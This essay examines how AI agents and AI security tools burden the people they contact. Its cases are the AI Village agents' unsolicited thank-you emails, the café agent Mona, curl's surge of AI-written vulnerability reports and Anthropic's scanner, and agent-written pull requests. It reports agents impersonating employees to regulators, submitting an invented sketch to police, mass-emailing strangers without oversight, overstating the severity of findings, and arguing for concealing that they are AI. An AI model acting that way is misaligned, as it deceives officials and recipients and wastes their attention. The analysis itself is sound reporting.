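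After sending each email, the agents checked that Gmail had confirmed it and that the number of messages in the "Sent" folder had gone up by one. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's log of that week, records hundreds of emails and one confirmed warm response, from a business that repairs cane chairs. An AI model wrote the log's summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

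On Christmas Day the agent Claude Opus 4.5 emailed thanks to three well-known programmers within half an hour. One was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web. The email to Pike praised his four decades of work and ended with a notice that the project behind the agent publishes all conversations with its AI system by default. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his furious response on the social network Bluesky. Pike, who did not complain about his own lost time, was angry that people were spending trillions on equipment and "blowing up society", yet found time to "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software".

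Other recipients replied more briefly. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop."

The programmer Simon Willison pieced the events together from the project's public data. Sage had written about its agents' false claims in the autumn, but Willison thinks that missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. In his view, the fault was letting them email strangers without a human reviewing each message. He argues that taking time out of a stranger's day "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

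Binksmith answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal". He conceded that Sage should have changed its instructions in the autumn, and said that people had reacted more negatively than Sage had expected. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking also quotes him defending the experiment on the grounds that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

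### What the objection rests on

Binksmith is right if we count only the time the emails took. Pike probably spent longer writing his post than reading the email, and if 300 people each spent 30 seconds on a thank-you note, they lost two and a half hours in total.

The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from a single instruction to find 500 people who should hear about the sender's project and write each of them a customised email. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on the email, one such instruction takes over four hours of their time in total. The emails also take longer to recognise than a mass mailing, because they link the project to the recipient's own work, often to obscure parts of it. Sloan calls this dishonest and says it raises the "noise floor", which makes it harder for sincere people to get a hearing. Counting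 seconds leaves out this harm, because people who give up on email from strangers save time but miss letters they would have liked.

Sometimes all the emails go to one recipient. Planning Magazine reports that an AI platform may have helped generate 20,000 emails to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a public agency in Southern California, before its board voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances. Spending half a minute on each email would take one official about four working weeks.

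Sloan's example also shows a gap in Willison's rule. Someone decided to contact those 500 strangers, but made a single decision for all of them. A human decision protects recipients only if the human considers each one, and doing so also limits how many emails one person can send.

A general appeal to consent is a weaker basis for the objection. Nobody can agree in advance to a first message from a stranger, and a rule requiring such consent would also forbid fan mail from humans. Sloan considers cold emails "totally fine" if they are either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. Requiring consent is easier to defend when it applies only to making people part of an experiment and publishing their replies. Sage could probably have learned much of what it wanted to know by letting the agents write to volunteers.

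Willison made this narrower objection again in May 2026, about a Stockholm café where the company Andon Labs had put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained permits, chose suppliers and hired the staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that after a mistake, Mona often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Mona also sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen to get an outdoor seating permit, and they returned it for revision. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

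Willison finds this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note, because these recipients had to do something. The suppliers can partly protect themselves by charging for changed orders or dropping the customer. The police can't stop dealing with an applicant who wastes their time, so the objection is strongest in their case.

Willison's remark that thanks from an AI system "can't possibly feel meaningful" comes closer to explaining Pike's anger at a single email than any of this does. Pike already knew that he had helped create Go. A thank-you note can show him that somebody remembered his work and took the trouble to write, and that effort makes the thanks credible. According to the project's log, the agent spent about six minutes on the email, probably longer than anyone needs to read it, but no person spent that time. The email therefore had almost no benefit for Pike, so even a few seconds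 of his attention were too many.

This objection applies to thanks and praise, and much less to useful information. A warning about a broken web page is just as useful from an agent as from a person. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes an agent that found his blog posts, connected them to a product idea and wrote to him with something relevant, which he says is "more than most human readers do".

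### From a ban to an approval queue

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, which would have moved the burden from people receiving email to project maintainers. Binksmith also forbade pull requests and comments on GitHub, which hosts many of those projects, 37 minutes later. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and built a web form through which people could ask for help. They sent Binksmith a detailed request to approve it and spent the afternoon checking for an answer.

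Willison at first thought it would be safer to disable the agents' email accounts than to instruct them, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open an account elsewhere. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm do you know where your AI agent is* notes that an agent able to email real people is no longer in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the outside world.

In early 2026 the agents organised a park clean-up. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, their formal requests for human helpers got no response, but 13 people signed up, some after coming across the project online. One of them cleaned a park in Philadelphia on their own initiative.

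That spring the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, and Binksmith extended the ban to websites that had not shown an interest in the agents' posts. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro reported cancelling its planned outreach on one site and moving to platforms that welcome AI. Sage then introduced a tool for the agents to request permission to contact people. Approvals were slow, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, and a bug lost the first day's requests.

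The campaign raised $510, down from $1,984 a year earlier. The ban may have contributed, but Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames the shrinking of the human audience that had supplied most of the earlier donations. The agents did not write less, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

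By June 2026, AI Village's agents had to submit the recipient and text of any unsolicited message to Sage for approval. Sage approves a message only if it offers "substantial value to the human recipient". AI Village explains in its FAQ that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. The agents can still reply to people who write to them first.

This is close to what Willison had asked for. Somebody at Sage now screens each message before a stranger has to, so part of the attention comes from the sender instead of the recipient. The slow approvals during the fundraiser probably indicate how much attention this screening takes.

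### Whether it pays an agent to declare itself

The Christmas emails were openly from an AI system, but that did not placate Pike. Their sender name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. A label is more useful if it also names the person or organisation responsible.

Some recipients now refuse AI-written email, labeled or not. *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers with around 450,000 subscribers, uses a bot to answer it. Easton's *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach* reproduces one reply. The bot had classified the email as AI-generated and "borderline AI slop", and would not forward it to a human. The newsletter had also blocked the sender's entire domain, which would stop email from any person using that domain.

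The post's author is an AI agent that does marketing for a social network for agents and says it discloses this in its email signature. After the block, it held back five more pitches and turned to publishing on sites that accept AI writing. It also listed the kinds of people and organisations it thought it could still reach by cold email, including universities and individual developers with no such bot. A filter like this saves the newsletter's staff time, but some of the email may go instead to people with weaker filters.

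Hiding that an AI wrote an email also has risks. The investor Paul Graham, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says he has never knowingly finished an email "signed by a human but written by AI", because it feels like being lied to. He may have finished some without realizing that an AI wrote them.

In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a self-described AI agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The writer complained that websites refused it exactly as they would an undeclared bot, even though it declared itself an AI in everything it posted. It concluded that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Schneier accepts that the writer may have been a person posing as an agent, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

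An AI agent benefits from hiding that it is an AI when refusal depends on somebody noticing, as it does with email. If a website blocks all automated visitors with a test they cannot pass, hiding doesn't help the agent, and disclosure neither helps nor harms it.

Suppose recipients spot and delete 70 of every 100 undeclared AI emails and read the other 30. If they delete every declared AI email, senders get more emails read by not declaring them. Recipients could block the domains of senders they catch, but this favours declaring only if they spare the domains of senders who declare, and a blocked sender can always register a new domain. If recipients instead read 40 of every 100 declared emails, senders would get more emails read by declaring them, even without any blocking.

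Recipients would all save time if agents declared themselves, because they could sort their mail at a glance. But each recipient saves the most time by deleting declared emails unread, which gives senders a reason to hide that an agent wrote them. Someone who reads a few of these emails uses their own attention to encourage honesty that mostly benefits other people. DB Pro, in an account of two emails from agents, predicts that senders will try to look more human while inbox software gets better at detecting agents, until a typo becomes valuable as a sign that a person typed the message. Agents can make typos too, so that sign would not stay reliable for long.

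## Security reports to curl: from false reports to too many true ones

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, can't delete reports of security flaws unread, as people can with unwanted email. A serious flaw could harm a great many people. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and still leads its development, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, in phones, cars, games consoles and much else.

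From late 2024, people using AI sent curl more and more reports of flaws that did not exist. By the spring of 2026 the false reports had almost disappeared, and accurate ones were arriving faster than the team could handle them. Stenberg has blogged about both problems as they happened.

### Checking one report

In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers handled the three or four security reports that curl received each week. One of them usually answered within an hour, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Several maintainers then ran any test code the reporter had supplied and asked questions to work out whether the fault existed and whether an attacker could use it. This took anywhere from hours to several days.

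Most reports went no further. For a real vulnerability, the team still had to do the following:

1. Agree with the reporter how severe it is (low, medium, high or critical) and write a first patch.
2. Find out which versions of curl have the flaw and which change introduced it, and write an advisory explaining all this.
3. Reserve a number for it in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
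4. Warn the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the fixed version comes out.
5. Publish the advisory on release day, along with the original report.

A false report never reaches this list, but somebody has to show that it is false. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts Stenberg's favourite example, from May 2025. The reporter claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and supplied a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had been inexperienced with such reports and had wasted "far too much time" on this one.

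Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. If each report takes the team four hours in total, an invented figure within the range he gave, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from 24 hours to between 80 and 120.

### Why forms, bans and shaming failed

Stenberg suspected that people were sending these reports for money. Curl's bug bounty offered rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Between 2019 and January 2026, it paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 per flaw. If an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce, a sender who gets the average reward breaks even if one report in 1,150 succeeds. Reviewing 1,150 reports at four hours each would take the team more than two working years.

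He first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said yes, and then nobody did, presumably because a "yes" could only count against the report. Banning people did little, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though it can only deter people who care about their account's reputation.

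Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the prospect of a reward tempted people to invent problems, which overloaded the team.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), the curl team reported that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations, to GitHub, and some reporters may not have found the new address. The team disliked GitHub's system and returned to HackerOne on 1 March. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that a project with no bounty had seen these reports rise by 600%, so money can't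 have been the only motive.

The tools were also improving. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Better models probably did more than the end of the bounty to eliminate invented reports, because the number of reports soon rose again although curl no longer offered money for them.

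A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed keeping the bounty and charging $10 per report, with $20 back if the team accepts it. A reporter would then break even if the team accepted half of their reports, so the fee would have stopped most of the reports sent in 2025. But $10 pays for only ten minutes of checking at $60 an hour, and an honest reporter would lose the $10 if they found a real bug that didn't affect security.

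### Too many accurate reports

In *The Pressure*, a May 2026 post, Stenberg dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. In his weekly letter of 11 April 2026, he counted seven new reports that week and said the rate for the year was a little over double that of 2025. The team confirmed one of the seven as a vulnerability. Most of the other reports he was seeing at the time described real bugs that weren't security problems, or unclear documentation.

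In October 2026, about ten reports a day came in over one weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October, roughly twenty times the rate of September 2025. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five of the seven people full-time, weekends included.

Accurate reports also take longer to check than invented ones, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk he gave that month. The team can drop an invented report once it finds that the function in it doesn't exist. With a real fault, the team has to decide whether it endangers anyone, which AI tools are still bad at judging. Even the maintainers find this difficult. Stenberg's letter of 18 April 2026 records that one Friday in April they confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was just a bug.

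Many reports describe strange combinations of curl's options that no real program is likely to use. Such combinations are almost endless, so the tools could keep finding them for a very long time. Different people also run the same tools on the same code and report the same faults. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

### Why curl doesn't ignore them

Opponents of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the "slop". In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he answers that the word no longer fits, because the reports are "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent, so ignoring AI-assisted reports would mean ignoring all of them.

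No law obliges an open-source project to fix its flaws, but leaving known flaws in place would put curl's users at risk and damage its reputation. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, and their contracts include secure releases.

The team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it didn't because the CVE catalogue has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, somebody else will, and the project will have to deal with it anyway.

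Correct output can therefore overload its recipients more than false output does. Maintainers can't safely skip a true report as they can an invented one, because the next person with the same tool can find the same vulnerability.

### Minor flaws in public, and two pull requests each

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg says the team could quickly judge over 90% of recent submissions to be below high severity.

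He concedes that this does not reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will help assess reports, write advisories and check fixes. Whenever curl discloses new flaws, researchers use their AI tools on the fixes to find gaps or similar mistakes, and he would rather have that scrutiny before a release.

The new policy puts users at some risk, because attackers can read the public reports too. Curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks, so a flaw may be public for almost two months before most users can install a fix. The old procedure also exposed minor flaws to some extent, because the team put their fixes in the public code before the release. But the team didn't mention that these fixes concerned security, so attackers had to work that out themselves. Somebody might also publicly post a serious flaw because they think it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely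 because it is "basically unheard of" for researchers to understate a problem.

The team has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and it rejects more reports of problems that would hurt nobody. This reduces work for the people who run curl, since they have to assess every published vulnerability.

AI-assisted pull requests also rose steeply that autumn. Many contributors pasted in long AI explanations instead of answering questions themselves, and Stenberg suspects that some of them did not understand the changes their agents had made. Curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Other projects use similar caps. A contributor whose agent can write twenty changes in an afternoon has to get the first two right before sending more, so it is the contributor who has to wait.

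A similar limit on vulnerability reports would be riskier, because it might block a serious one. The curl project's disclosure policy instead tells reporters to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice".

### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that five early, supposedly confirmed Mythos findings in curl shrank to one low-severity vulnerability after hours of checking.

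By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that skips human review for projects that ask it to. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

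Curl hardly fitted that description, since Stenberg had written on 20 October that its key maintainers were strained, overloaded and close to their limit. Even so, the maintainer Max Dymond signed curl up at the end of the month. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and the email also included 23 ordinary bugs.

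Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he then turned the 45 findings into separate public reports, using a script and a lot of manual work. He posted them over several days to spare the team. The other maintainers "worked fiercely" until they had a first verdict on every report.

| The team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
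| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the scanner flagged correct code as a vulnerability, and its proposed patch would have introduced that vulnerability.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, but only five identified a vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned Anthropic's claims of accuracy using a partial count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In the final count, most of the reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities still described real bugs. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Curl had also just tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the number that qualified.

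The label matters because an ordinary bug needs only a fix, while even a minor vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE number. The scanner didn't exaggerate the severity of the curl findings, but its record in Anthropic's wider programme was worse. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings there high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings. Maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories, so the comparison mostly leaves out findings they rejected altogether, and the true gap is probably wider.

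Stenberg also finds AI-written reports excessively long, however simple the fault, and says that people still write much better ones. In a good report, a person first explains the problem in one short paragraph and then attaches the rest. This takes the sender a few minutes and saves time for everyone who reads the report.

Many of the findings came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs still had no fix. Asking senders for more patches would help only if the patches were good. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom removed every known way of exploiting the flaw without also changing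 how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. Those were hard cases and newer models have been released since, but a maintainer still has to check a patch before relying on it.

### What signing up changed

Stenberg writes of the email, "But sure, we did ask them to do this". Because curl takes part by choice, it can stop, and he says it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings remain so trivial. He also thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found the same faults and reported them separately. The team might then have had to sort out duplicates as well.

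Signing up for OSS Scanner did not shorten the work, however, because the maintainers had to review findings that Anthropic would otherwise have had people review first. They also signed up without knowing how many findings they would receive. Leaving the service stops only future reports, and the team still has to deal with the 45 possible flaws it already knows about.

Consent could be more specific. If curl had agreed to receive only findings that the scanner rated medium or higher, it would have received one report instead of 45, and that one turned out to be low severity. The team would have missed four minor vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs, most of which no user had run into. That might have been the better choice for a team at its limit, at least until the queue was shorter.

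Stenberg is happy with AI tools that he runs himself. By February 2026 they had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. The maintainers can choose when to run a scan and stop reading its results when they have enough to fix.

### A scan for $315

In his October slides, Stenberg quotes a calculation from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* of what a scan costs the people who read its results. The article recommends monitoring programs while they run, and Contrast sells security software that does this.

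The company had the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, including 1,000 of high severity. Contrast assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes per finding:

$72 × ½ × 3,560 ≈ $128,000

Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, about 400 times as much. The $315 is the actual cost of the scan, but the $128,000 is a projection that assumes half an hour per finding, and Contrast admits that many of the findings were not worth that much time. The scan also used Contrast's simplest set-up. On the other hand, half an hour is short compared with the hours or days that curl's team spends on a report.

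Contrast also tried three kinds of scan on a smaller program of 50,000 lines. The table adds the cost of checking the findings, again at $36 each.

| Scan | Cost of scan | Findings | Cost of checking | Scan's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $3 | 36 | $1,296 | 0.2% |
| Several specialised agents | $50 | 8 | $288 | 15% |
| Claude Security, a commercial scanner | $236 | 19 | $684 | 26% |

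The simple scan also missed the two clearest real flaws, which the other two found. A firm that scans its own code pays both costs, so it would save money by choosing the specialised agents. Someone who scans another person's project pays only for the scan, so choosing the simple one saves them $47 but costs the maintainers an extra $1,008.

The article's counts need some caution because they are inconsistent. Contrast reports 59 different findings from these scans and says all three scanners flagged three of them. Counting those three once per scanner gives a total of at least 65, but the scanners returned 63.

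Recipients could use AI to sort the findings, which Contrast also tested. A panel of three models voted on 523 findings and confirmed 14.9% of them. Engineers checked the findings left after this sorting, and half were still wrong. Such a panel could save recipients a lot of reading, but they would still have to check the remaining findings and would risk losing real flaws among those the panel discarded.

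### What happened to 37,966 findings

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the figures for 2 November 2026. The ledger listed 7,349 of 37,966 findings, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

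By that count, maintainers had fixed only 4% of what they had received, but 217 is probably too low. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings as "patched upstream" out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects, or 12%. VulnCheck also counts only 15 new fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard's figure rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over about the same period. More than half of the 4,866 open reports had been added to the ledger since September, so many maintainers may have had only a few weeks to respond. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own interest in the subject.

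Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic (2026) also counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as true positives, so a finding can count as true and still be of no use to the person who receives it.

At Contrast's figure of half an hour per finding, one person would need about seven and a half years to check the remaining 31,590 findings. Anthropic's human review spares maintainers most of that work, but it delays warnings about real flaws. In September Garrity found 18 published cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. A long delay also gives attackers more time to find the same flaws, though of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

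### What users gain and what maintainers pay

The surge in reports has made curl safer. Version 8.23.0, released on 14 October 2026, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one report had revealed "a rather significant flaw". It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the team had rated high severity. Every report in those months involved AI, so this one presumably did too. Billions of copies of curl are in use, so preventing even one serious attack could be worth far more than all the hours the team spent on reports that year.

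The case is weaker for findings like the 45 in the OSS Scanner email. At four hours each, they would have taken the team 180 hours, which would cost $10,800 at $60 an hour. Five minor vulnerabilities and 36 bugs might be worth that to so many users, but the users had not run into them. The team could have spent the same 180 hours on the more serious reports in the queue.

Curl's experience with Aisle, a security company that also uses AI, was much better. Its engineers found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other person or group. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports "nothing but positive experiences". Skilled people at Aisle vouched for the findings, and its employees contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Aisle thus did part of the work that the OSS Scanner email left to the maintainers.

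Most of the benefit goes to companies and individuals who use curl for free, while a small team checks the reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude. At $60 an hour, the donations would pay for about 13 hours of work on each of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, if the money reached the maintainers. The credits can pay for more scanning and for draft patches, but not for the time maintainers spend checking the results.

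## Pull requests written by AI agents in open-source projects

Someone who submits a pull request is asking maintainers to adopt the code and look after it from then on, whereas a security report only requires them to check a claim about code they already have. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. They made up over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, when agents drafted about a sixth as many. Based on GitHub's figures, requests without an agent's draft also seem to have increased, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September.

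Developers now merge (accept into a project) over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. But GitHub writes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that reviewing one "still takes a human about as long as it ever did".

These figures cover the whole site, where many people use agents on their own projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories (where projects' code is stored) of critical open-source software. Agents appeared as co-authors on 2% of pull requests there in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The true share is probably higher, because many contributors don't credit their agents.

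### Twelve requests in three hours

Apache DataFusion, the query engine that Andrew Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. At half an hour each, 500 reviews would take one person more than six working weeks. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first request more than tripled. Lamb reports that one account opened 12 requests in under three hours. Several others sent requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some accounts had submitted over 500 requests.

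Much of the burden fell on people who had contributed to DataFusion for years. Lamb used to review newcomers' work first, because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. By October 2026 it often took him weeks to get back to established contributors, and larger projects, such as choosing a better order for joining tables, moved more slowly than he wanted.

DataFusion made four changes that autumn:

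1. Contributors without write access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly, can have only three requests open at a time. Drafts don't count.
2. The project's AI policy tells agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers quickly close requests that lack it.
3. A script finds accounts that send many requests and probably put little effort into each. Maintainers close these requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output.
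4. Automated tests run in the contributors' own GitHub accounts.

Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but came to see these contributors as "effectively stealing my attention". He also asks for changes much more often. After he asked one author to read the long code comments in a request and explain them in their own words, the added lines fell from 1,526 to 1,164. Another request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. Lamb only has to write a few sentences to ask for changes, and the contributor has to do most of the work. This approach fails when the contributor simply pastes Lamb's comments into an agent, because Lamb then has another version to read.

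On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still rising, and Lamb did not expect that to change. It might have risen faster without the new rules, but DataFusion introduced them so close together that only the effect of the change to testing can be distinguished.

### Making contributors run their own tests

Projects usually build and test each proposed version of the program automatically before a person reviews it. DataFusion used to do this for every contributor, using computing capacity that GitHub provides to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the project. Tests had always started within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn of 2026 they waited more than seven hours. Anyone who sent 12 pull requests delayed everyone else's tests without paying anything.

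Contributors prepare their changes in a fork, a copy of the project in their own GitHub account. DataFusion now runs the tests there, using the contributor's own capacity. Someone who opens 12 pull requests now waits for 12 sets of tests, but other people don't. Waiting times in the main project fell back to minutes.

Requiring contributors to run tests before sending a pull request is similar to Dwork and Naor's idea of requiring email senders to use computing time. It works better here because the project needs the test results anyway, and a contributor with one small change hardly notices the time the tests take. But it does little to discourage people from sending requests, since an agent's user can leave the tests running overnight. A reviewer saves time only if a failed test persuades the contributor not to send the request.

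### Does AI-written code take longer to review?

Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that people go through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code comes from AI. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the source of that figure, draws on 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation concerns one block of changed lines, so a pull request can contain many. Conversations in which people reviewed code averaged 1.76 comments when a human had written it and about 1.97 when an agent had. That 11.8% increase amounts to about one extra comment in every five conversations.

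The 11.8% difference is therefore small, and it comes from only 6,519 conversations in which people reviewed an agent's code. It also counts the agents' own replies, so the reviewers may not have written any more than usual. Reviews of agent-written code led directly to a related change less often, in 17.5% of conversations compared with 47.6% for human-written code, though some of the others led to one after more discussion. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't. The reviewer wished it had said so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

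Counting comments also misses the time reviewers spend reading and testing code, which is probably most of the extra work. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code-review experience the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would withhold approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
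| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review because nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61.1% of reviewers said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code. These answers are self-reported, and nobody timed the reviews. But working through the critical cases takes much longer than checking that the tests passed, so the true difference in effort could easily exceed 11.8%.

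In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers chose which pull requests to review based on how easy they were to review and whether the contributor would answer questions and maintain the code later. Reviewers did not reject requests just because AI had written them. When a request falls short on these criteria, the reviewer has to do the missing work, which the paper calls "reviewability debt".

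### Obvious slop and expensive requests

Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, and most were small and quick to deal with. The median request changed 37 lines. Maintainers merged only 11 of the requests and typically closed the rest within about six and a half hours. The requests came from just 76 of the 10,000 popular repositories searched, and two repositories accounted for 42% of them. The true number of slop requests is higher because many projects never use the label. But obvious slop probably takes up much less of maintainers' time than requests that look good enough to review.

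Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to review. They used 33,707 such requests from 2,807 repositories and counted a request as high-effort if it ranked in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. They trained a model to predict this from what maintainers can see when a request arrives, such as how many lines and files it changes.

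Given a random pair of pull requests, one that takes a lot of work to review and one that takes less, the model ranked the more demanding one higher 96% of the time, and 83% of the time in repositories it had not seen before. A model that relied on the requests' descriptions did so only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so a maintainer can learn almost nothing from a polished description about how much work a request will take.

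If maintainers set aside the fifth of pull requests predicted to take the most effort to review, they catch 69% of those that do take a lot of effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests take a lot of effort. Maintainers would set aside 138 of them, along with 62 other requests, and miss the remaining 62. Some of the missed requests are small changes that look harmless but stall when a reviewer gives feedback that calls for judgement.

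Dao and colleagues recommend flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting complex ones without a plan, and closing those whose authors don't respond for 14 days. However, a request can attract many comments because it is important. The model estimates how much effort a review will take but not how much the project would gain, so a maintainer who relied on it alone would also turn away useful redesigns. Dao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest exceptions for requests that address a known issue.

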